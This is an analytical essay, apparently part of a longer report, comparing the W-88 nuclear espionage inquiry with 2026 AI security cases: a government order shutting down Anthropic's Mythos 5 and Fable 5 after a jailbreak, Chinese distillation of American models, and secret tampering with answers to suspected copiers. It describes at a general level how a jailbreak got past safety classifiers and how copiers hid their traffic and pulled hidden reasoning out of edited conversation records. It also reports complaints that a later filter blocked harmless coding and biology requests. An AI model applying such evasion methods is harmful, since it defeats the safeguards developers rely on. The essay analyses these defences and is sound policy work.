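The government had also been too lenient with Lee if it believed he was a spy. The FBI at first wanted him to keep his access to secrets so he would not notice the investigation. In August 1997 its director, Louis Freeh, told the Energy Department that the investigation should not stop it from ending Lee's access. The department waited another 16 months to do so. Lee made one of his most sensitive tapes in 1997, according to the Justice Department's *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*.

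Moving a scientist to unclassified work requires much weaker evidence than jailing him. Suppose the move does 1 unit of harm if he is innocent and prevents 20 units if he is a spy. The move is then justified if his chance of guilt is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If the leaker was certainly one of the 11 people on the list, including Lee, and all were equally likely, each would have had a 9% chance of guilt and the government should have moved them all. If there was only an even chance that the list included the leaker, each person's chance would have been 4.5%, too low to justify moving anyone. So even this mild precaution depended on how widely the information had spread, which the FBI had misjudged.

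### What the intelligence changed

The discovery mainly led to tighter security at the laboratories, and even that took years. In November 1996 a senior Energy Department official ordered new measures, which the laboratories did not carry out. The FBI made 16 recommendations the following April. President Clinton issued a directive on counterintelligence in February 1998, but the laboratories did not receive the department's plan for implementing it until March 1999, when the case was already in the newspapers.

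The government then moved faster. On 2 April 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson halted work on the laboratories' classified computers until they were more secure. The department introduced lie-detector tests for employees in sensitive jobs and asked for $31.2 million for counterintelligence in 2000, four times what it had in 1998. Congress created a new agency within the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration, to run the weapons programme.

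Almost none of this required proof that China had the W-88. The president's advisory board found that most of the department's security problems dated back 20 years, so a policy of assuming theft would have justified fixing them much earlier. The department had lacked the will to act, and the news coverage supplied some. That was a real benefit of disclosure, but the FBI also lost its chance to look for the source quietly, and some people at the laboratories worried that the tense atmosphere was harming their research.

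The damage to relations with China was more limited. Congress had already banned the Energy Department from working with China on nuclear weapons, and in October 1999 it suspended laboratory visits by citizens of China and other sensitive countries until officials certified that security was adequate. Richardson soon announced that he would grant exceptions. The administration said that foreign visitors had not compromised any warhead secrets, so there was little evidence that secrets had leaked by the route the suspension closed. The CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), written by the outside experts who had checked the damage assessment, also warned against overlooking what the United States gained from contacts with Chinese weapons scientists.

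None of the four reviews led to a known change in the W-88's design or in American nuclear posture. By Clinton's count, the United States had more than 6,000 long-range nuclear weapons and China had fewer than two dozen. A warhead also works just as well after someone copies its plans. A thief with stolen AI weights, however, can search them for inputs that make the model misbehave, and those inputs would also work on the owner's copy. An owner who learned of a theft might therefore have reason to retrain or replace a model it was using for something important.

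The one US proposal for limiting China's use of the secrets was a treaty banning nuclear tests. Senators Byron Dorgan and Arlen Specter argued that China might be unable to do much with stolen designs if it couldn't test them. China had suspended its tests in 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. A ban on testing could limit the use of a stolen warhead design somewhat as restricting access to chips could limit the use of stolen weights.

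### The leak that nobody found

While the FBI concentrated on Lee, any other source could have gone on leaking. The bureau did not widen its search until 1999. Investigators then found that W-88 documents containing the compromised information had circulated widely among contractors and military offices. Some of these documents dated from before 1984, the earliest year the original search covered.

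The best clue came from mistakes in the walk-in's document. By November 1999 the FBI had reportedly traced them to one of the organisations that assembled the weapon from its parts. The candidates included Sandia National Laboratories, the defence company Lockheed Martin and the Navy. By October 2000 the investigation had shifted towards the Pentagon and its contractors, because intelligence agencies had concluded that China had acquired more missile secrets than nuclear ones. This took them years, partly because they struggled to translate 13,000 pages of Chinese documents. In May 2001 Senator Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said there was no doubt that espionage had occurred, but that nobody yet knew how China got the information or from whom.

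An AI developer could deliberately create a clue like those mistakes by making tiny, harmless changes to the weights, different in each place it stores them. If investigators later obtained part of a stolen file, the changes could show which copy it came from, unless the thief had retrained the model enough to obscure them. The changes would not identify the thief. Without such a clue, a developer might dismiss an engineer when the thief was getting in through a cloud company that hosts the model, and the thief would then take the next model the same way.

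## The June 2026 order against Mythos and Fable: acting on a suspicion

In the W-88 inquiry, American investigators had good evidence that China held the secrets, but they misused it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two models made by the American developer Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on evidence the government did not disclose. Anthropic then switched both off for everyone. According to one report, officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but none of them is reported to have alleged that China had stolen the weights.

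### From the jailbreak to the shutdown

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different protections. Anthropic released both on 9 June, Mythos to selected members of Project Glasswing and Fable to the public. Fable came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards.

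*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did the same day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May or early June | Officials ask Anthropic to cut off a foreign telecoms company, and it does |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
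| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | The order arrives at 5:21 pm, and by 10 pm both models are offline |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets more than 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use the models and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reading of a copy. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for all of them.

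The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, citing Politico, reports that officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company got a 90-minute deadline and no earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat. The deadline may have followed a day of calls, but then the company had some warning.

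### Competing explanations

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the government's case on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it, and that officials had then acted reluctantly.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which weaker models found the same flaws. Every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the one working exploit that Fable had produced. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, there was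 no point in trying to keep this particular ability from China.

Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, published by Semafor, that according to one unnamed person, the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

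In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) wrote that, according to Semafor, the group had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, but Semafor's text does not say so. The difference matters because Anthropic could have shut out a group that depended on the jailbreak by blocking it, but a group with access to Mythos would not have needed the jailbreak.

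Two days later, the Washington Post reported on a likely candidate for the unidentified group in Semafor's story. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* summarises the Post's account. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Glasswing. Anthropic then told officials that it had given access to about 50 more, and took several days to name them. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* infers that the company was the group in Semafor's story.

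That is probably right, though no official has confirmed it in these accounts. The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said it had revoked the organisation's access without any such threat. If these reports all concern the same company, Anthropic's denial to Semafor was accurate but narrow, because the government had raised the matter before the talks about the jailbreak began.

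Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reports that South Korea's three big telecoms operators all denied involvement. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Shin (2026) reports in *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership* that the Korean members of Glasswing had their login details but had not yet started using Mythos actively. If the suspect was one of them, it may have gained almost nothing.

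*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) still described Mythos in August as a model that China could not access. This is weak evidence against the suspicion, since a group with access would have had good reason to hide it.

The suspicion probably made officials more willing to act, and the jailbreak triggered the order. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out, according to the Post, but the government imposed none until Jassy's call. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, denied in July that the order was based on the call. He told a House committee that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

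### What the order could stop

Someone who uses a model over the internet never sees its weights, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. A group with access to Mythos could have collected software flaws, working exploits, or answers with which to train a model of its own. The order could not take any of that back. It could only prevent the group from collecting more, and whether it did even that depends on who the group was:

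| If the suspected group was | What the order achieved | A narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| A Glasswing member that Anthropic had already cut off | Nothing further | None needed |
| A Glasswing member that still had access | Ended its access | Close that account |
| An intruder using an unknown customer's account | Ended its access, along with everyone else's | Search the records for it |

The order is easiest to justify in the third case. If nobody knows which account an intruder is using, closing every account is the only immediate way to shut the intruder out. But only Anthropic could have looked for the account. It required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, which was longer than Fable had existed. Anthropic says officials did not mention Chinese access in the talks before the order. If so, it had no reason to search for an intruder from China. When the government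 had named a company weeks earlier, Anthropic quickly cut that company off without affecting other customers.

If China had stolen the weights, the same order would not have stopped it from running its copy, but American companies would have lost the model they were using to find their own flaws. A government that confused access to a model with possession of its weights could therefore leave defenders without the model while a rival still had it.

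### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been out for only three days, so few users can have come to depend on it. The company's other models kept working. Some trials stopped, and the British MP Al Carns said these included pilots in British hospitals.

Defenders lost more. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that Chinese models were only months behind and that the order had taken the best tools from defenders (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). That complaint is fair for companies that patch their own products. But open-source volunteers already had well over a thousand reports waiting, so two or three weeks without new ones probably delayed few fixes.

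Foreign members of Glasswing waited longest for access because the partial lifting on 26 June covered only American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. Japan's government had meanwhile begun talking more to OpenAI and Google. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, said that fear of another cutoff gave open models a big advantage. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the order may have won Chinese developers some customers, even though it was meant to keep American AI from China.

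No public estimate of Anthropic's lost revenue seems to exist. The company had been offering Fable to subscribers at no extra charge for a short period, probably at a loss, so the shutdown may have saved it money on computing. The shutdown posed a greater danger to its plans to sell shares. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that investors would have to consider that the government might switch off Anthropic's models at any time.

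The government may also have made it harder for itself to learn about the next problem. Anthropic had itself told officials about the extra Glasswing members, and Amazon had voluntarily reported the jailbreak. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that developers might now be less open with the government about their models.

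### The case for acting quickly

Officials had reasons not to wait. Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release. Then a company it trusted reported a way around the safeguards on a version that anyone could use. A hacker can save a working exploit in minutes, while a proper evaluation takes weeks. The government can also reverse a shutdown, as it did here, but it cannot take back what an attacker has already learned about a flaw. And because Fable was only three days old, shutting it down then would be less disruptive than doing so later.

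Suppose, for illustration, that each day offline does 1 unit of harm and each day of hostile use would do 8. A shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance of hostile use is above 1 in 8, or 12.5%. A government that put the chance at 30% would be right to act the same evening. But suppose Anthropic could search its records in three days and had a 90% chance of finding a hostile user if there was one. If the search found nothing, the chance would fall to about 4%, which is below the threshold, and the models should be switched back on. If Anthropic found a hostile user, it could close that account. On these figures, the need for speed justifies a shutdown of three days rather than 18.

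A more dangerous jailbreak would change the figures, and on 12 June officials could not be sure how dangerous this one was. They could have suspended Fable while they found out and left Mythos with the American members of Glasswing, whom they had already approved. They adopted essentially this arrangement two weeks later.

### What ended it

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's experts rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implied.

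Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing future models, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department kept the power to reimpose the controls.

These steps made sense whether or not the suspicion about China was true. The filter dealt with a jailbreak that Amazon had demonstrated, and reporting malicious activity is sensible whoever is responsible. The step most relevant to the suspicion was the partial lifting of the order, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department assessed the risk of Mythos reaching the wrong hands and listed the organisations that could use it without a licence. But a government could want such a list simply because Anthropic had added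 50 members without asking.

The filter continues to hinder ordinary programming because it blocks more harmless requests. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that after Fable returned, some users complained of tighter restrictions on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

### Judging an order without its evidence

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026) explains that Lutnick's letter cited a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter did not identify which military uses the models enabled, or explain why a danger from a few countries justified a ban on every foreigner. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked for the factual basis, the technical tests and the standard of evidence in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published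 as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They offered to meet in a classified setting. A month later Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called, and said the order had not needed review by other departments.

The government could have sent this letter because it had reliable intelligence from China or because it held a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the shutdown online, according to Fortune (2026). Sacks denied that the dispute had played any part. Suppose an outsider initially saw a 30% chance that officials had strong evidence of Chinese access. If officials would issue such an order 90% of the time with that evidence and 45% of the time without it, the order should raise the outsider's estimate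 only to 46%. Lifting the order later added little evidence, because the government might have restored the models in either case once Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak and officials had checked who was using Mythos.

Secrecy may have been justified, depending on where the suspicion came from, which outsiders cannot tell. If it came from an informant or an intercept, officials could cite the jailbreak as a convincing public reason to act and avoid exposing the source, though the leak to Semafor undermined that explanation within a day. If it came from Anthropic's list of partners, there was no secret source to protect, and officials could have explained themselves with little harm.

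People with security clearances could check the evidence. Bellows found the errors in the W-88 inquiry because he could read the secret files, but by then Wen Ho Lee was in jail. A closed briefing in June would have let members of Congress test the evidence while the models were still offline. Allied governments, whose companies and agencies had also lost access to Mythos, would still have had to trust Washington's account.

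## Copied AI models: what naming the copiers achieved

The American government never showed the public its evidence for the June order, but it was more open about a different complaint. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory dated 8 September, accused six Chinese companies by name of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. American developers had made similar accusations since February. The developers had the evidence in their own records and could act on it without telling anyone, so the case helps to separate the benefit of knowing about the copying from the benefit of making it public.

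### Traces in the victim's logs

Unlike a thief who has the weights, a copier must keep sending questions to the developer, or to a company that hosts the developer's model, to get answers to train on. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sorts the traces these questions leave into four kinds: what the copier asks for, who holds the account, where on the internet the requests come from, and how the account is used over time.

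Copiers can disguise most of these. Many buy access from "transfer stations", Chinese resellers that use false identities and mix the copying with ordinary requests for translation or code. One reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal operating expenses. But copiers still have to send the model their questions. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is ordinary, but tens of thousands of near-identical ones from hundreds of accounts reveal the copying.

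Developers still can't see some of the copying. Amazon's cloud service promises its customers not to pass their questions and answers to the companies whose models it hosts, so Anthropic may see little of what a copier does there. Copiers can also buy records of other customers' conversations with a model, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers much harder to stop than direct attacks. Buying records is the form of copying closest to weight theft, because the developer sees only an ordinary customer asking ordinary questions in its logs.

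### The first accusations

In February OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and had disguised where the requests came from, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts without saying who was behind it. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and explained how it had identified them. Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and similar data pointed to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic did not share the data, so outsiders could not check the match.

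MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. An equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers behind DeepSeek's R1 model, so CNAS overstates the difference when it claims that each share would be larger by orders of magnitude. DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges, so if they were of average length it collected only about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens.

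On April 22nd the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283, a bill to identify and punish this kind of copying. A White House memo the next day accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. It promised to share information with developers and help them coordinate, commitments that Lawfare found underwhelming. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested that the copying might be a poor long-term strategy, since the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as defences improved.

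### What the September advisory showed

The advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They also listed the American models that several of the companies had copied and the skills those companies wanted. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement.

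Some of the detail the agencies gave seems to go beyond what a developer could learn from its own logs. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes passages on how the companies route requests through central systems, choose the cheapest path and strip out identifying data automatically. The agencies may have had a source inside the companies, or they may have read what Chinese engineers publish. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found researchers openly describing how they trained models on answers from American ones.

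Other details came from the developers. For example, both the advisory and Anthropic's February post report that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Counting the two as independent confirmation would be the same mistake that the FBI's summary encouraged in the W-88 inquiry.

The agencies list models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1. DeepSeek kept updating V3 that year, so it may have trained a later version on those models' answers, but then the stated period is wrong. The error does little to weaken the general accusation, for which there is plenty of other evidence, but it shows why an accuser should let the developers check a document like this before publishing it.

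On the Chinese state's role, the agencies wrote only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability between 55% and 80%, so the probability could be above or below the 73% threshold in the opening example. The government could also have known about the copying without directing it. SecureWorld notes that the advisory contains no direct evidence that the state ran the campaigns, and AsiaOne found government documents that encourage distillation in general but do not instruct companies to copy American models. This evidence is enough to justify action against the companies but would only weakly support punishing the Chinese state.

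China answered differently in private:

| Accusation | Setting | China's reply |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo, April | Public | The embassy called it "pure slander" |
| Commerce Department officials, July | Private talks in Chengdu | Regulators defended distillation as a standard technique, but were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property |
| Joint advisory, September | Public | The foreign ministry rejected "unfounded accusations or smears", and China later warned of "countermeasures" |

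PC Gamer reported the embassy's reply, and *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reported the ministry's. The regulators in Chengdu made no concrete commitment either, so the private approach achieved little. But they did accept that some copying might be wrong, which no Chinese spokesperson has done in public.

### What changed

Anthropic banned accounts, and the resellers replaced them within hours. Anthropic also shared technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, though CNAS reported in June that doubts about competition law and a federal privacy statute were slowing this kind of sharing. In September the agencies were still recommending that companies share what they knew, but did not say who should organise it.

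Sanctions were slower still. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that the government had not yet put any company on the Entity List, the main American export blacklist, for distillation. The list might not have helped much. Z.AI had been on it since January 2025 for assisting China's military, yet according to the advisory it went on to distil billions of tokens from American models. CNAS explains that the rules behind the list do not treat answering questions over the internet as an export.

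Evidence matters more for sanctions than for account bans, because a developer can reopen an account it closed by mistake, while a government that blacklists the wrong company may start a trade dispute. Just Security warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. The legal standard for the Entity List is fairly low, "reasonable cause to believe" based on specific facts, and the developers' logs probably meet it for the companies they named. By publishing, the developers gave the government a record it could cite without exposing any informant.

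Disclosure may have made request data less useful for identifying copiers. Copiers who read in February that Anthropic had matched this data to staff profiles had a good reason to remove it. By September the agencies were describing software that did so, though nobody has shown that the disclosure led to the software. Any loss was limited, because copiers still have to send the model questions, which the logs record even if the copiers know about the logging. American filters likewise kept catching debris from Soviet bomb tests after the Soviets learned about the filters.

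### Did the copying fall?

Reported copying rose in the months after the first accusations. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba between May and July 2026, over nine times the total it had reported for three companies in February, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. By September it was accusing seven laboratories, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

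Part of the increase may come from better detection. Alibaba was also not among the three companies Anthropic named in February, so the figures cannot show whether those companies became more cautious. But publicity did not deter the industry as a whole. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the agencies reported that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3.

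The amount of data harvested by copiers fell in the autumn. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods cut it by 90 to 99%, but describes the evidence as early. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure counts reasoning tokens, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Copiers value this working because it teaches a student model how to solve a problem as well as the solution.

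*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes Anthropic's methods. Customers with new accounts can no longer edit the record of an earlier conversation, which copiers had done to extract hidden reasoning. Classifiers block other attempts. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since 24 September they have been charged for blocked requests. Anthropic shut some accounts less than two hours after an attack began.

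The company also found that a model trained on full records of Claude's reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. So a copier that loses 99% of the reasoning tokens can still reach most of the higher score by training on summaries. It can also turn to other developers' models, a risk that Anthropic acknowledged when it urged them to adopt similar defences.

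In November, independent evidence emerged that the defences were hurting copiers. Z.AI delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an anonymous source who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. That is one person's account, but it fits Anthropic's figures, and a company trying to raise money or sell its models has little reason to spread such news about itself.

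A new American rule on overseas data centres, in force since 19 November, will make later delays harder to interpret. Moonshot expects it might need 12 months or more between major releases, instead of six, if it loses all its computing power abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the two pressures together, and outsiders will struggle to separate their effects.

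Almost none of the autumn improvement depended on a public accusation. The restriction on editing applied to accounts created after 31 August, so Anthropic must have designed it before the advisory appeared. The company needed to know how the copiers worked and be willing to annoy some customers and lose money. It turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, which it called meaningful revenue. Naming the copiers may have helped indirectly, by making it embarrassing for an American developer to keep selling to them.

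It is also unclear how much the copying helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers disagreed, crediting better engineering, data and model design just as much. CNAS explains that outsiders cannot settle this because they would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, and they have neither the model nor the data.

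### Altering the answers

The agencies also advised developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. According to SecureWorld, the options are to reason less thoroughly, take a different but correct route to the answer, or change the style. Developers should not tell the suspects, because the suspects would then switch accounts. But they should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change the answers.

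Because the agencies published this advice, copiers know to expect the tactic. The advisory describes companies that already test the quality of the answers they receive to spot countermeasures. They can send the same question from several accounts and compare the results. The tactic is still useful, because a copier that suspects some of its data will have to check all of it. But the publicity also makes honest customers suspect the answers they receive, and they are less able to check them.

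The harm to those customers depends on how common copying is. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a copier, and a filter catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest requests. In a million requests, it flags 900 from copiers and 999 honest ones, so more than half of the altered answers go to honest users. If copiers instead send one request in 100, about 90% of the altered answers go to copiers.

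Anthropic's classifier has a false alarm rate below 0.1%, 许 reports, so the invented filter is a fair example. But the classifier blocks requests openly. A customer blocked by mistake loses some time and pays for the request, but can then complain or rephrase. A hospital or an engineering firm that received a deliberately shallow answer would not know it had been given one. Correct answers in a different style do much less harm, so developers that want to use this tactic should start with those.

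Repeated flags on one account would be stronger evidence than a single flag, but weaker than they look, because an honest company that grades thousands of essays with Claude may trigger the same filter every day for the same innocent reason.

### Farewell

The United States once had much better information about the people stealing technology, and used it to deceive them. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who assessed technology stolen from the West, began passing documents to French counter-intelligence, which gave him the codename Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that July. Gus Weiss, who worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, described the case in *The Farewell Dossier*, a 1996 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Vetrov provided more than 4,000 documents, which identified over 200 officers of Line X, the part of the KGB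 that collected technology abroad, and showed what technology Moscow still wanted.

Weiss suggested giving the Soviets some of the items on their list, altered to pass inspection and fail later. The CIA began doing so in 1982. By Weiss's account, flawed chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Outsiders have little other evidence of the damage, and Weiss had reason to judge the operation favorably because he had proposed it.

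The best-known story about the operation, that sabotaged software caused an enormous pipeline explosion in Siberia in 1982, is also the least certain. Thomas Reed, another member of Reagan's staff, told it in his 2004 memoir *At the Abyss*. Weiss's article mentions turbines but not software or an explosion. A former head of the KGB in the Tyumen region told the Moscow Times that bad construction had caused a pipeline blast that year and that workers had repaired the damage within a day. He might have lied to protect the KGB's reputation, but nobody has produced a document that supports Reed, so the story should not count as evidence of what deception can achieve.

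The deception depended on Moscow trusting the officers who stole for it. In April 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials, and over the next two years the United States and its allies broke up much of the remaining Line X network. This stopped a great deal of theft, but the KGB also learned that someone had betrayed the network and that anything its officers had acquired might be a trap. The allies could no longer supply faulty goods through officers they had sent home.

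Vetrov had stopped supplying documents in February 1982, when the Soviet police arrested him for killing a man. The KGB later discovered his spying, and the Soviet Union executed him in 1985. French officials reportedly showed a Soviet diplomat one of the stolen documents during the 1983 expulsions, which may have helped to expose him. By Axelrod's reasoning, a source that has stopped reporting is a good one to use. But his model counts only the loss of future reports, not the danger to the person who supplied the earlier ones.

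In the Farewell operation, the CIA knew which goods Moscow wanted and which officers were trying to get them, whereas a developer altering answers to suspected copiers usually has only a suspicious pattern of requests and a false name to go on. A mistake by the CIA would also have been serious, because an innocent factory might have installed a turbine built to fail.

Deception can't undo a theft of weights, but it could work against the next one. A developer that knew the thief's route could leave a damaged model at the end of it. Without knowing the route, the developer would not know where to put the decoy, and its own engineers might use the damaged model by mistake. The thief would presumably test the model, so the damage would have to be subtle. Faults planted by an American developer could also reach American users, because businesses in the United States already use Chinese models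 such as Kimi K3.

### Choosing whom to tell

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, explains why governments that discover another state breaking international rules often keep quiet. An accusation detailed enough to persuade people reveals how the accuser found out, and leaving out the details to protect the source makes it easy to deny. The developers largely avoided this problem when they reported distillation, because the evidence came from their own logs. A government that learned of stolen weights from an informant in Beijing would face the full problem.

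Carnegie and Carson's answer is an organisation that can receive intelligence in confidence, check it and announce its own conclusions. Their main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began accepting more intelligence from governments after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's hidden nuclear programme. In February 1993 its board saw American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The agency already had laboratory results that contradicted North Korea's declarations. When it demanded access to the sites, North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The arrangement helped convince other governments, but it could not make North Korea comply.

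The organisation also has to stay independent of the governments that supply it. The UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq lost much of their credibility in 1999, after press reports that American intelligence had used their work as cover for eavesdropping.

CNAS has proposed something similar for distillation. Companies would turn suspicious signals into hashes, short codes that reveal nothing about the original, and send them to a shared database. If two companies submitted the same hash, both would know they were probably dealing with one campaign, without showing each other their customers' questions.

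Hashes could also help with stolen weights. If an American agency obtained a fragment of a stolen file from an informant, the developer could give a trusted body hashes of every small block of its model, and the body could check the fragment against them. A match would show allies that the fragment was genuine without revealing the weights or the informant. But allies would still have to take the agency's word that the fragment came from China, since the agency could have got it from the developer. The test would also fail if the thieves had retrained the model, because the hashes would no longer match.

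The right amount to reveal depends on what each audience could do with it:

| Audience | What it could do | What it would need to know | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Close the thief's route, and scan software with the stolen version | Which version, and roughly when it was taken | Alerting an insider who helped the thief |
| Allies | Patch their systems and restrict chips | Enough to believe the claim | More people who could leak it |
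| The public | Install patches, and press for new laws | A credible summary | Pressure on the government to overreact |
| The rival | Discuss limits, or guard the model better | Very little, since it knows what it has | Exposing the source |

The developer should normally be told first, because it can do the most and needs the least information. It does not need to know who the informant is or even which country has the file. CNAS suggests that the NSA share such findings without revealing sources and methods, and that the government arrange security clearances for a few people at each company. Those people would need to work outside the team that the thief might have recruited from.

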